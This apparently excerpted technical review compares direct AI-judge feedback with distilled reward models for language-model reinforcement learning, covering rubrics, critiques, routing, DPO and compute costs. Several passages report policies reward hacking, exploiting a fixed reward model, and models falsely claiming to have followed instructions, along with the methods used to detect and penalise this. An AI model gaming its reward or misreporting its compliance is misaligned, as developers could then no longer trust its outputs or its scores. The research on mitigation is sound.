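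Part of the measured gain may also come from the policy adapting to its judge, because in the main experiments GPT-4o mini both judged answers during training and graded the HealthBench answers afterwards. The rubric-trained policy beat the one trained on plain grades by as much as 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where the judge doesn't influence the scoring.

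The rubric's criteria have to fit the prompt. In Gunjal's experiments, a generic list with items such as "response is concise" did worse because it missed what each question required. This probably also explains a poor result in Shen's test, where Shen and colleagues used one fixed rubric for the whole dataset to save computation. With that rubric, Qwen3-8B ranked only 74.5% of the GSM8K pairs correctly.

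Checklists also record which aspects of the responses improve during training, which developers can't tell from a reward model's scores. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. The policy improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but still failed some on content and facts. A developer who sees this halfway through a run can adjust the training.

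### Written critiques

All the methods so far need only one token of output per question. A developer can also have the judge write an assessment that ends with a verdict, which a program then extracts from the text. Shen and colleagues avoid this because it takes longer and because the program can't read some of the verdicts.

The extra time allows the labeler to do more computation. A scalar reward model makes one pass over a response, whatever the response contains. If an answer claims that 17 × 24 is 418, a reasoning judge can multiply the numbers in its own text, get 408 and mark the answer down, whereas a scalar model has to detect the error within its single pass. A reasoning judge can also trace a program line by line or compare a dozen claims in a summary with the source. This is the most convincing argument for direct feedback, and the JudgeBench comparison by Liu and colleagues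 is consistent with it. In that comparison, o3-mini was far ahead on coding, while the reward model did better on knowledge questions, where there is less to work out.

Reasoning doesn't help everywhere. When Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L explain its reasoning before choosing between two chat responses, its agreement with human annotators on helpfulness rose from 67.8% to 69.1% with a short prompt. With a detailed prompt, agreement rose from 67.6% to 67.8% on helpfulness and did not change on harmlessness. PaLM 2 L is a 2023 model with no training in reasoning, so current reasoning judges may well gain more. But it isn't obvious what a judge would calculate to decide something like which reply is friendlier.

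### Comparisons within the group

GRPO already produces several responses to each prompt, so a developer can also have the judge compare them directly. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 this way on tasks such as creative writing. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 writes several responses, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics.

The comparisons still have to become numbers. A simple rule gives each response the share of its comparisons that it wins. For a group of $G$ responses,

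$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j),$$

where $P(y_i \succ y_j)$ is the judge's probability that response $i$ is better than response $j$, averaged over both orders to remove position bias. With four responses and a clear ranking, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

A judge that compares responses doesn't need a stable scale. Two poems may both deserve a 7, and the judge may still be able to pick the better one. But pointwise grading needs only one query per response, while comparing every pair takes 6 queries for four responses and 120 for sixteen, and querying both orders doubles this. The average reward under this rule is also always 0.5 within a group, because each comparison divides one point between two responses, however good both are. The reward curve therefore stays flat even if the policy improves greatly, so a developer has to measure progress in some other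 way.

### A scorer that needs no retraining

The original motive for d-RLAIF was that reward models go stale. Developers usually train a reward model on responses from the starting policy. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. A developer can retrain the reward model on newer responses, but Lee and colleagues point out that this is time-consuming. An off-the-shelf labeler was never trained on the starting policy's responses, so its scores don't depend on the policy staying close to them.

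In a small illustration of the difference, Shen and colleagues compared their prompted judge with a 6.7-billion-parameter scorer trained to recognise correct solutions to GSM8K problems. The scorer was right for 87.5% of the GSM8K pairs, nearly the same as the judge's 88.0%. On the SVAMP pairs, the scorer fell to 80.5%, while the judge, which had no training on either dataset, rose to 93.0%.

A prompted labeler still misjudges some kinds of responses. It avoids only the error that comes from training a reward model on responses from an earlier version of the language model.

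The standard is also easier to change with direct feedback. If a developer wants the policy to stop padding its answers, the distilled route requires collecting new labels, retraining the reward model and testing it again, whereas the direct route only requires adding a line to the labeler's prompt. Lee and colleagues moved the same labeler from summaries to chat responses by replacing a few sentences of instructions. In one experiment, *Rubricon* (2026) changes only the rubrics between two training runs, keeping the model, recipe and data fixed. Kimi K2's critic uses some rubrics that express the assistant's basic values and others meant to rule out reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote more for particular kinds of instruction.

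A prompt edit that looks like an improvement may make the labeler worse. When Lee and colleagues added eight solved examples to their detailed prompt for judging summaries, PaLM 2 L's agreement with human annotators dropped from 77.4% to 69.8%. A developer therefore has to test each new prompt before training with it.

### Policies that judge their own responses

The labeler does not have to be a better model than the policy. In Lee's experiment on helpful dialogue, the labeler and the starting policy were the same checkpoint (the same saved weights). Human evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting policy about two-thirds of the time.

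*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can improve by training on its own judgements because language models are often better at judging responses than at writing them. A policy that samples eight answers to a question will usually produce some that are better than others. If the judge can identify the better ones, training makes answers like them more frequent, and the policy learns to do reliably what it previously did occasionally. On this account, self-judging can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

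Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, in sizes from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It answers "True" or "False" to each criterion of a rubric. Because they have the judge's weights, they can also find out which parts of a response led to its verdict. Each token enters the judge as a vector $e_t$. They compute the gradient $g_t$, which describes how the log-probability of the verdict changes as this vector changes, and multiply the two:

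$$b_t = g_t^{\top} e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t \, r(x,y).$$

The product $b_t$ estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict, and the shares $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. If a medical answer scores 0.5 for telling the patient when to call an ambulance, most of the 0.5 should go to the sentence containing that advice, instead of all of it being given at the end. Each token's return counts only the rewards from its own position onwards, so later sentences get no credit for the advice.

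On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 with a reward given only for the whole response. A separate 30-billion-parameter model graded the responses, which makes this somewhat stronger evidence than scores from the training judge. However, a developer could compute the same gradients through a distilled reward model, so the result is not strictly an argument for the direct route.

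### Developers that score with judges

Moonshot also has K2 judge its own responses, but trains it for the task. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to act as a critic from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating the critic with K2's latest responses to problems whose answers a program can check. These updates are meant to improve the critic's judgement on problems without a right answer and to keep its standards in step with the policy. The report credits the whole procedure with broad improvements, but its account of the method does not isolate the critic's contribution.

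K2's other rewards include judges for narrower tasks. For complex instructions, code checks measurable requirements such as length, a language model judges the rest, and another check looks for responses in which the model falsely claims to have followed an instruction. Moonshot also trained a judge to detect sentences that make factual claims without support in the context.

DeepSeek appears to have moved in the same direction. For R1, it distilled DeepSeek-V3's judgements into a reward model. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of reading notes and not the company's own account, reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself instead of a separate scalar reward model to evaluate responses on tasks that are hard to verify. The developers train the policy's writing and judging together.

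Checklists have become a common form of direct feedback among researchers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes their use in training policies of 4 to 235 billion parameters to follow complex instructions. It also cites a study in which combining rewards for checkable answers with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. The judges in these experiments are often fairly small models.

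| Source | Judge | Trained to judge? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS | No | PaLM 2 XS |
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | No | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B | No | 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Frozen copy of the starting policy | No | 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| *Autorubric* | Gemini 3 Flash preview | No | Qwen3-4B |
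| *Rubricon* | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No | Qwen3.5-9B |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Kimi K2, about 1 trillion parameters | Yes | Kimi K2 |

The researchers mostly prompt a small or inexpensive general model, while Moonshot uses the model it is training and teaches it to judge. The argument from checking supports having a far larger reasoning model read every response, but none of them does this, most likely because of the expense.

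## Designs between the two

Some designs fall between having a large labeler judge every response and having a small model do all the scoring. The labeler can judge only the responses that the small model is likely to get wrong, or it can keep labeling samples of new responses so that the small model keeps learning. The small model can also be trained as a judge that writes critiques. A policy can also learn from the labeler's preferences without any reward score.

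### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a small preference model with DeepSeek-R1. The preference model starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reads a prompt with two responses, estimates how much better one is than the other, and computes how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the estimate is used. Otherwise the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons about the two responses and picks one or declares a tie.

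A small model can be unsure simply because two responses are about equally good, and a better judge won't help much there. Xu and colleagues want to find pairs unlike anything in the training data, where a better judge might well help. They take the preference model's internal representation of a pair and pass it through a fixed random transformation, which gives a vector of features $\phi$. After training, they go through the training pairs once more and build a matrix $\Sigma$, which is small in directions where many training pairs lie and large in directions where few do. The uncertainty of a new pair is

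$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi},$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor.

As a simplified example, suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\Sigma$ is 1 in a direction that no training pair shares. A new pair with a feature vector of length 1 in that direction has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. If a hundred training pairs had pointed the same way, $\Sigma$ would have fallen to about 0.04 there and the uncertainty to 1.02. The thresholds in the experiments lie between 1.20 and 1.45, so the unfamiliar pair would go to the judge under most of them, and the familiar pair under none.

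The method needs a pairwise preference model because an ordinary reward model's scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant. One reward model might score two responses 3 and 1, and another might score them 13 and 11. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the 10-point disagreement between the models doesn't indicate uncertainty. A pairwise model estimates the difference directly.

Differences are also enough for reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues use a close relative of GRPO in which the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. With $K$ responses, the advantage is

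$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \bigl(r_i - r_j\bigr),$$

so a response that is better than three others by 2, 1 and 0 points has an advantage of 1. For pairs that went to the judge, the researchers convert the verdict into a difference. They treat a win as a probability close to 1 and a tie as 0.5, then apply the inverse of the sigmoid. A probability of 0.95 would become a difference of 2.94, and a tie becomes 0.

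They tested the router on RM-Bench against a version that sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending a random 44.1% of the pairs to the judge closes 45% of the gap between the small model and the judge, as one would expect. Choosing the same share by uncertainty closes 69% of it. Most of the improvement comes from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, and coding, where it rose from 54.2% to 78.3%. On safety questions, the small model was already about as good as DeepSeek-R1.

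The benefit in training was much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended questions graded by a strong model. The starting policy scored 24.5%. Training with the preference model alone raised this to 28.1%, and routing 18.3% of the pairs by uncertainty raised it to 29.8%. Routing a similar share at random gave 28.5%, but routing 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, worse than no routing. There is no obvious reason why a few verdicts from a better judge would do harm, so differences of one or two points here may well be chance.

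No policy in the experiment learned from DeepSeek-R1 alone, so the results don't show how much of the judge's benefit the router preserves. The preference model learned from about 6,800 human comparisons, not from the judge's verdicts. The same calculation would work for a model distilled from the judge, but it would catch only some of that model's errors. A distilled student that rewards elaborate formatting, like the one Zhou and colleagues trained, may have learned to do so from thousands of ordinary pairs. It would then have low uncertainty when it misjudged similar pairs, and the router would not send those pairs to the judge.

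### Keeping the reward model up to date

The router uses each of the judge's verdicts once and then discards it. Xu and colleagues mention that the small model could also be trained on those verdicts. This would address staleness, because the verdicts concern responses the current policy has just written.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more labels at the start wouldn't be enough. A reward model can't represent every detail of the labeler's preferences, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the dataset. Even with unlimited responses from the starting policy, the reward model would be fitted to the wrong responses once the policy had changed.

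Their remedy needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs at intervals, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a policy $\pi_{\text{now}}$, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the preferred response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of six. Ackermann and colleagues report better policies than standard RLHF produces on summarisation and chat. The method gets less reliable as the policy moves away from the starting policy, because a few pairs with very large weights start to dominate. It also can't show how the labeler would judge a trick that doesn't appear in the old data.

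That requires the labeler to judge new responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this in rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as both the labeler and the gold judge. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the labeler chose between them, and a new reward model with only 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the choices. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the new reward model.

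Over four rounds, the small reward model's scores came closer to the labeler's, and the policies improved. The labeler's score for the first-round policy became negative when that policy moved very far from its starting point, while the scores for later policies stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth.

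Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest labels. Restarting the policy from the original checkpoint in every round was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next. But restarting also discards the policy's real improvements, which limits how far training can go.

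Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update the reward model continuously. At every step, a 9-billion-parameter policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the labeler judges one pair of responses per prompt. The reward model learns from these 64 judgements and then provides the reward for the policy's next update, which uses 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts. The policy therefore writes 2,048 responses for every 64 pairs the labeler judges. The labeler is a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers use to simulate human choices.

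The reward model also determines which pairs the labeler sees. It has 100 small additional networks that each predict the labeler's choice, and the pair on which their predictions vary most goes to the labeler. The predictions depend only on score differences, so the arbitrary constant that causes problems in ordinary reward models cancels out. For one prompt, which asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the pair expected to be least informative is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair expected to be most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

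With fewer than 20,000 labels, this procedure matched a policy whose reward model was trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Fresh responses and the choice of pairs together produce the improvement. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would achieve what otherwise takes a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their experiments. The same labeler supplied the evaluation scores, so the experiment measures how quickly a policy learns that labeler's preferences, not how good they are.

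In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with a reward model that compares an answer with a reference solution. The policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 54.9% before training. With a fixed reward model, it fell to 38.9%, while the reward climbed almost to its maximum. When the researchers updated the reward model at every step, accuracy reached 58.0%, slightly above the 57.5% they got by checking answers with a rule.

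The fixed reward model scored 89.4% on a benchmark of mathematical answers, and the updated one stayed around 89.7% throughout training. A good benchmark score therefore did not protect against reward hacking, and the updates helped without raising that score much.

These three experiments are only indirect evidence for relabeling by an AI judge, because none of them had a prompted language model relabel the policy's responses, although nothing in the procedure rules it out. Wolf's and Asghari's labelers were large reward models. In the *Cooper* experiment, a rule finds a correct response among those the policy has just written, an assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the pair serves as training data. This method works only where a program can check answers, which is where developers need a labeler least.

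*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move towards updating the reward model and the policy together. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out that this has its own risk, because the policy's responses become the reward model's next training data, so each policy update also affects the future reward model. The paper analyses the process as a game between the two models.

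A developer can also correct a reward model without retraining it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward model remains the main source of reward, and a separate language model reads samples of the policy's responses during training. Each response is labelled by whether its advantage was positive, which helps the language model find undesirable behaviours that training is reinforcing. It writes rubric criteria for these behaviours, which lower the reward of later responses. When the policy stops showing a behaviour, the criterion for it is dropped.

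### Small judges that write critiques

Even an up-to-date reward model does not preserve the labeler's reasoning. Zhou and colleagues used their teacher model's critiques to construct better training pairs, but their student model still produced only a number. A developer can instead train a small model to write a critique before giving its verdict.

The simplest way to train a small judge is to collect critiques from a large judge and train the small one to reproduce them. During training, the small judge always continues text that the large judge wrote, but in use it continues its own, and an early mistake may lead to a situation the training examples never covered. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the small judge writes its own critiques and gets a reward when the verdict is correct. But a critique may run to thousands of tokens, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which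 tokens led to the right or wrong verdict.

On-policy distillation combines the advantages of both methods. The small judge writes a critique, and the teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The teacher doesn't have to generate anything, so this takes one forward pass. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, use the technique to train a judge. Write $j_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the critique, $q$ for the teacher's probability and $p$ for the student's. The training signal for that token is

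$$a_t = \log q(j_t) - \log p(j_t),$$

limited to a fixed range so that no single token dominates.

Suppose the student writes that a program handles empty lists "correctly", and gave that word a probability of 0.6. Given the same code and the critique up to that point, the teacher gives the word a probability of 0.06. The signal is log(0.06/0.6) = −2.3, so training makes the word less likely there. If the student had given a token 0.2 and the teacher 0.8, the signal would be +1.4. A critique of 3,000 tokens provides 3,000 signals, one for each token, on the kind of text the student will produce when it works alone.

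Su and colleagues trained three teachers separately by reinforcement learning, one each to judge mathematics, code and safety. Each critique went to the teacher for its subject. The teachers also read a list of criteria, such as whether a refusal was excessive. The student never saw this list but gradually learned to apply the criteria. Mathematics critiques were long and made up 63% of all tokens, so the researchers reweighted the subjects to stop mathematics from dominating.

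Across eight benchmarks and two starting models, on-policy distillation gave an average score about 5% higher, in relative terms, than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once. The stronger starting model averaged 65.5% over twelve sets of response pairs before training, and the student trained from it averaged 79.5%. The three specialists, each judging its own subject, averaged 79.1%. On JudgeBench, however, the student scored 73.1%, below the specialists' 75.4% but above the 69.0% of the judge trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

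The specialists each have 7 billion parameters, like the student, so the experiment shows that one judge can learn the skills of three others its own size, but not that a small judge can learn the skills of a much larger one. The method as described also needs the teacher's token probabilities and a shared vocabulary, which rules out many hosted labelers. The main experiments measure how accurately the judge picks the better response, but don't train a policy on its judgements.

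The resulting student judge is small but not especially fast, because it writes long judgements. Giving the teachers a list of criteria raised the student's accuracy by 1.7 points but also lengthened its average judgement from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both teacher and student. Each training example is a pair of responses with a human preference and a sentence or two explaining it. The student sees only the two responses, while the teacher also reads the explanation, which shifts its probabilities towards what the annotator cared about.

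This mainly teaches the student which criteria to apply. In one analysis, tokens that name or define a criterion made up 17% of the critiques but accounted for 44% of the total difference between teacher and student. In one case, the student was about to judge a story by its originality, but the teacher had read the annotator's explanation, which emphasised verifiable facts, and gave more weight to words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". On subjective questions, the resulting judges were 2 to 9 points more accurate than judges trained only on whether their verdicts were right. People wrote these explanations, but an AI labeler can write one for every pair it judges, so the approach might also work with AI feedback.

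### Learning from preferences without a reward

Both routes, and all the designs described so far, turn the labeler's judgements into a reward for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the reward and trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, much as a reward model is trained.

The method follows from the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose a policy maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The best possible policy then multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving this relation for the reward gives

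$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. Any policy can therefore be read as a reward model. Responses that it makes more likely than the starting policy did have a high implied reward, and responses that it makes less likely have a low one.

The next step is to put these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant cancels, because both responses belong to the same prompt, and the loss for one pair is

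$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some updates, the logarithm of the ratio is 5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. In a 100-token response, this changes the probability of an average token by about 5%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the difference inside the sigmoid is 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. Soft labels also work, because the implied rewards can replace the scores in the cross-entropy loss for reward models with no other change.

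To use DPO with AI feedback, a developer has the labeler judge a fixed set of response pairs and trains the policy on them. This requires no reward model and no sampling or scoring of new responses during training, so it resembles ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset. As in the distilled route, the labeler finishes its work before the policy starts to change. But in the distilled route the policy generates new responses during training, and the reward model estimates how good they are. With DPO on a fixed dataset, the policy learns only from existing responses, often written by other models.

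Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) use the same implied rewards in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They train a policy so that the differences between its implied rewards match the differences between a reward model's scores. The title could cause confusion because the reward model is the policy's teacher here, whereas in the distilled route it is the labeler's student.

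Online AI feedback, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), brings the labeler back into training. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, the labeler picks the better one, and a training step with a loss such as DPO's updates the policy before it writes the next pair. The feedback is direct in the sense that the labeler judges the policy's latest responses at every step, so the pairs never come from an outdated version of the policy.

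Asghari and colleagues tried several ways of updating a policy on fresh preferences without a reward model. The best of these did better than collecting all labels in advance, but much worse than their method with a continuously updated reward model. This is probably because a preference used directly affects the policy only through the two responses compared, whereas a reward model can apply what it learned from that comparison to thousands of other responses. They gave each method the same number of labels, which makes sense when each label stands for a human choice. If the labeler is a cheap model, a developer can make up some of the difference by collecting more labels.

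## What each route costs

Most of the cost of distillation comes before reinforcement learning starts, while all of the cost of direct feedback comes during it. Which route is cheaper depends mostly on how many responses the policy generates while the same scorer is in use.

### The break-even point

Suppose the labeler judges $K$ pairs, each in both orders to cancel position bias, at a cost of $c_{\text{pair}}$ per query. Training the student on these judgements costs $T$. The policy then writes $N$ responses during reinforcement learning. Scoring one of them costs $c_S$ with the student and $c_L$ with the labeler. The total costs are

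$$C_{\text{distilled}} = 2K\,c_{\text{pair}} + T + N c_S, \qquad C_{\text{direct}} = N c_L,$$

and they are equal when the number of responses is

$$N^* = \frac{2K\,c_{\text{pair}} + T}{c_L - c_S}.$$

Below $N^*$ direct feedback is cheaper, and above it distillation is.

The numbers in this example are invented, and costs are in units of $c_L$. The labeler judges 100,000 pairs, and a query about a pair costs 1.5 because the prompt contains two responses. Training the student costs 50,000, and scoring a response with it costs 0.1. The labels then cost 300,000, and the break-even point is 350,000/0.9, or about 389,000 responses. A run that scores 1,024 responses per step reaches that point after 380 steps. The table shows how the break-even point changes when one assumption changes at a time.

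| Assumption | Break-even in responses | Break-even in steps |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 389,000 | 380 |
| 10,000 pairs, with the training cost reduced in proportion | 39,000 | 38 |
| Five runs share the reward model | 78,000 per run | 76 per run |
| Scoring with the student costs half as much as with the labeler | 700,000 | 684 |
| The labeler costs ten times as much | 308,000 | 301 |

The last row shows that a more expensive labeler barely moves the break-even point, because the labels become more expensive along with the scores. But in a run of 1,200 steps, distillation saves about twelve times as much money with the expensive labeler as with the original one.

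Sharing the reward model between runs saves a lot, because developers often make many trial runs before the final one, and all of them count towards $N$. But if the developer changes what the labeler should look for, most of the 350,000 has to be spent again. Direct feedback is therefore usually cheaper for a developer who is still revising the criteria after every short run. At 100 steps, the distilled route in the example costs 3.5 times as much as direct feedback.

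The formula also has no positive solution if the student costs as much to run as the labeler. This was roughly the case in the head-to-head experiment by Lee and colleagues, which used PaLM 2 XS as the labeler on both routes and a reward model of the same size. The labeler and the reward model each scored a response in one forward pass, so distillation added the cost of labeling and training without making the scores noticeably cheaper.

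Distillation does save queries in their main summarisation experiment, where the labeler is the much larger PaLM 2 L. The reward model learned from about 92,000 pairs, each labeled in both orders, which took 184,000 queries. The policy then went through roughly 117,000 Reddit posts eight times, producing one response per post each time. Those responses needed about 935,000 rewards, five times the number of labeling queries.

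The difference can be far larger outside chat. Motif (Klissarov et al., 2023) trains an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack with rewards distilled from a language model's preferences. A chat policy gets one reward for a whole response, but a game agent may need one after every move. If an agent makes a billion moves and the labeler can answer 100 queries per second, asking about every move would take about 116 days, while labeling 100,000 pairs in both orders to train a reward model would take about 33 minutes. Saving the labeler's answers helps if the same situations recur, as they did in the simple games of Kwon's experiments, but a chat policy rarely writes the same response twice.

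### What makes a judgement expensive

The compute needed for a judgement depends first on how many parameters the labeler uses per token, and the labeler's total size can be a poor guide to this. An ordinary dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 120 billion parameters that uses 5 billion per token therefore does less arithmetic per token than a dense model with 8 billion.

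The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model is a better guide to memory than to compute, since all the experts have to be available. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for training agents on different kinds of hardware, lists the weights of Qwen3 at 15 GB for the 8-billion-parameter version and 61 GB for the 32-billion-parameter version, or about two bytes per parameter. At that rate, a model with 120 billion parameters needs 240 GB for its weights alone, which takes at least three GPUs with 80 GB each. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces this. A developer with only a few GPUs may be unable to run such a labeler beside the policy, even if each judgement would take little compute.

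The other large factor is how much the labeler writes. The GPU has to fetch the active weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed limits how fast the labeler can write, and much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Judging many responses at once helps because each fetch serves all of them.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, run at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The resulting judges generated an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning respectively, so the effort level alone changed the amount by a factor of 23. Scoring 1.2 million responses would require about 1.2 billion reasoning tokens with the high-effort judge and roughly 50 million with the low-effort one.

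Comparing responses in pairs within a group multiplies the compute again, because the number of queries grows with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues found that training a policy this way took roughly six times as long as training with pointwise scores on the same hardware, so they decided against larger experiments with pairwise judges.

### Prices per label

A developer who uses a hosted labeler pays by the token. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that one AI preference label for a pair of summaries cost $0.06 and one human label $0.67. The AI estimate used OpenAI's prices for GPT-4 at the time, $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. The prompt had 830 tokens, the labeler's explanation had 61, and the labeler judged each pair twice. The human estimate used Google Cloud's annotation rate of $0.11 per 50 words, applied to 304 words. It left out the cost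 of training annotators.

At these prices, labels for all 92,000 pairs would have cost about $5,200 from GPT-4 and $62,000 from people. Scoring 935,000 responses directly with GPT-4 would have cost about $14,000 if each prompt had 500 tokens and GPT-4 wrote nothing. Distillation would still have been cheaper after adding a moderate amount for training and running the reward model.

The token counts are more useful today than the dollar amounts. With a price of $a$ dollars per million tokens read and $b$ per million written, one label of this kind costs

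$$\frac{1660\,a + 122\,b}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

dollars. A hypothetical labeler at $1 and $5 would charge about a quarter of a cent, which brings the whole dataset to around $210. If it wrote 982 tokens of reasoning in each order instead of 61, the price per label would rise to 1.1 cents, and most of this would be for writing.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a more recent price in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They spent about $2.43 using GPT-4o to check 500 answers to science questions against rubrics, which produced 3,766 yes/no labels at 0.06 cents per label, or about half a cent per answer. Each label covers a single criterion, so the price per label isn't comparable to the price of a preference between two summaries.

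They used these labels to build a student that needs unusually little training. It combines Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with a linear classifier. The small model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and the classifier predicts GPT-4o's verdict from the model's internal representation of the last token. Only the classifier needs training, so $T$ is close to zero. $K$ can also be small. In a separate test of this design, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.805 when trained on 100 questions and 0.834 when trained on 1,000. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to detecting met and unmet criteria.

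The break-even point against GPT-4o is then very low, because the training labels cost as much as having GPT-4o score 500 responses, less than half of one 1,024-response step. Scoring 400 such steps with GPT-4o would cost about $2,000 at the same rate. This comparison assumes that the classifier is good enough to replace GPT-4o, which Xie and colleagues didn't test by training a policy with GPT-4o's own scores.

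### A full run in GPU-hours

Developers who run their own models need GPU time, and Liu and colleagues give enough detail to work out most of how much their method used. Their labeler, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses. They trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce its reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for matching its scores. These small models then judged the policies' responses and provided the rewards for training them. This is one of the designs that fall between the two main routes, since the student is distilled but still writes out its reasoning before it scores.

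| Stage | A100 GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the judge to imitate the labeler (2 or 3 passes through the data) | 8 | 20 to 30 | 160 to 240 |
| Reinforcement learning for the judge (100 to 200 steps) | 32 | 20 to 40 | 640 to 1,280 |
| Training one policy (up to 1,200 steps) | 32 | 120 | 3,840 |
| Running the judge during that training | 32 | 120 | 3,840 |

Training the judge took 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours in total, and running it for one policy took 2.5 to 5 times as much. The judges had 4 or 8 billion parameters, about the same as the policies, and occupied as many GPUs. According to the paper, a reasoning judge can take at least as much computation as the policy because it has to grade everything the policy writes.

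A judge trained to output only the score needed one or two passes of imitation and no reinforcement learning, so at the same speed it took about 80 to 160 GPU-hours to train. It also took much less compute to use. The researchers trained score-only judges with up to 14 billion parameters but stopped at 8 billion for reasoning judges because of the compute required.

Distillation into a small model therefore saves little if the small model still writes a thousand tokens, as the labeler does. In the formula, $c_S$ is no longer a tenth of $c_L$. It could even exceed $c_L$ if the labeler is a mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters and the small model is dense and writes just as much. A developer would have to time both. Liu's team neither reported how long gpt-oss-120b took to produce its labels nor tried it as the scorer during training.

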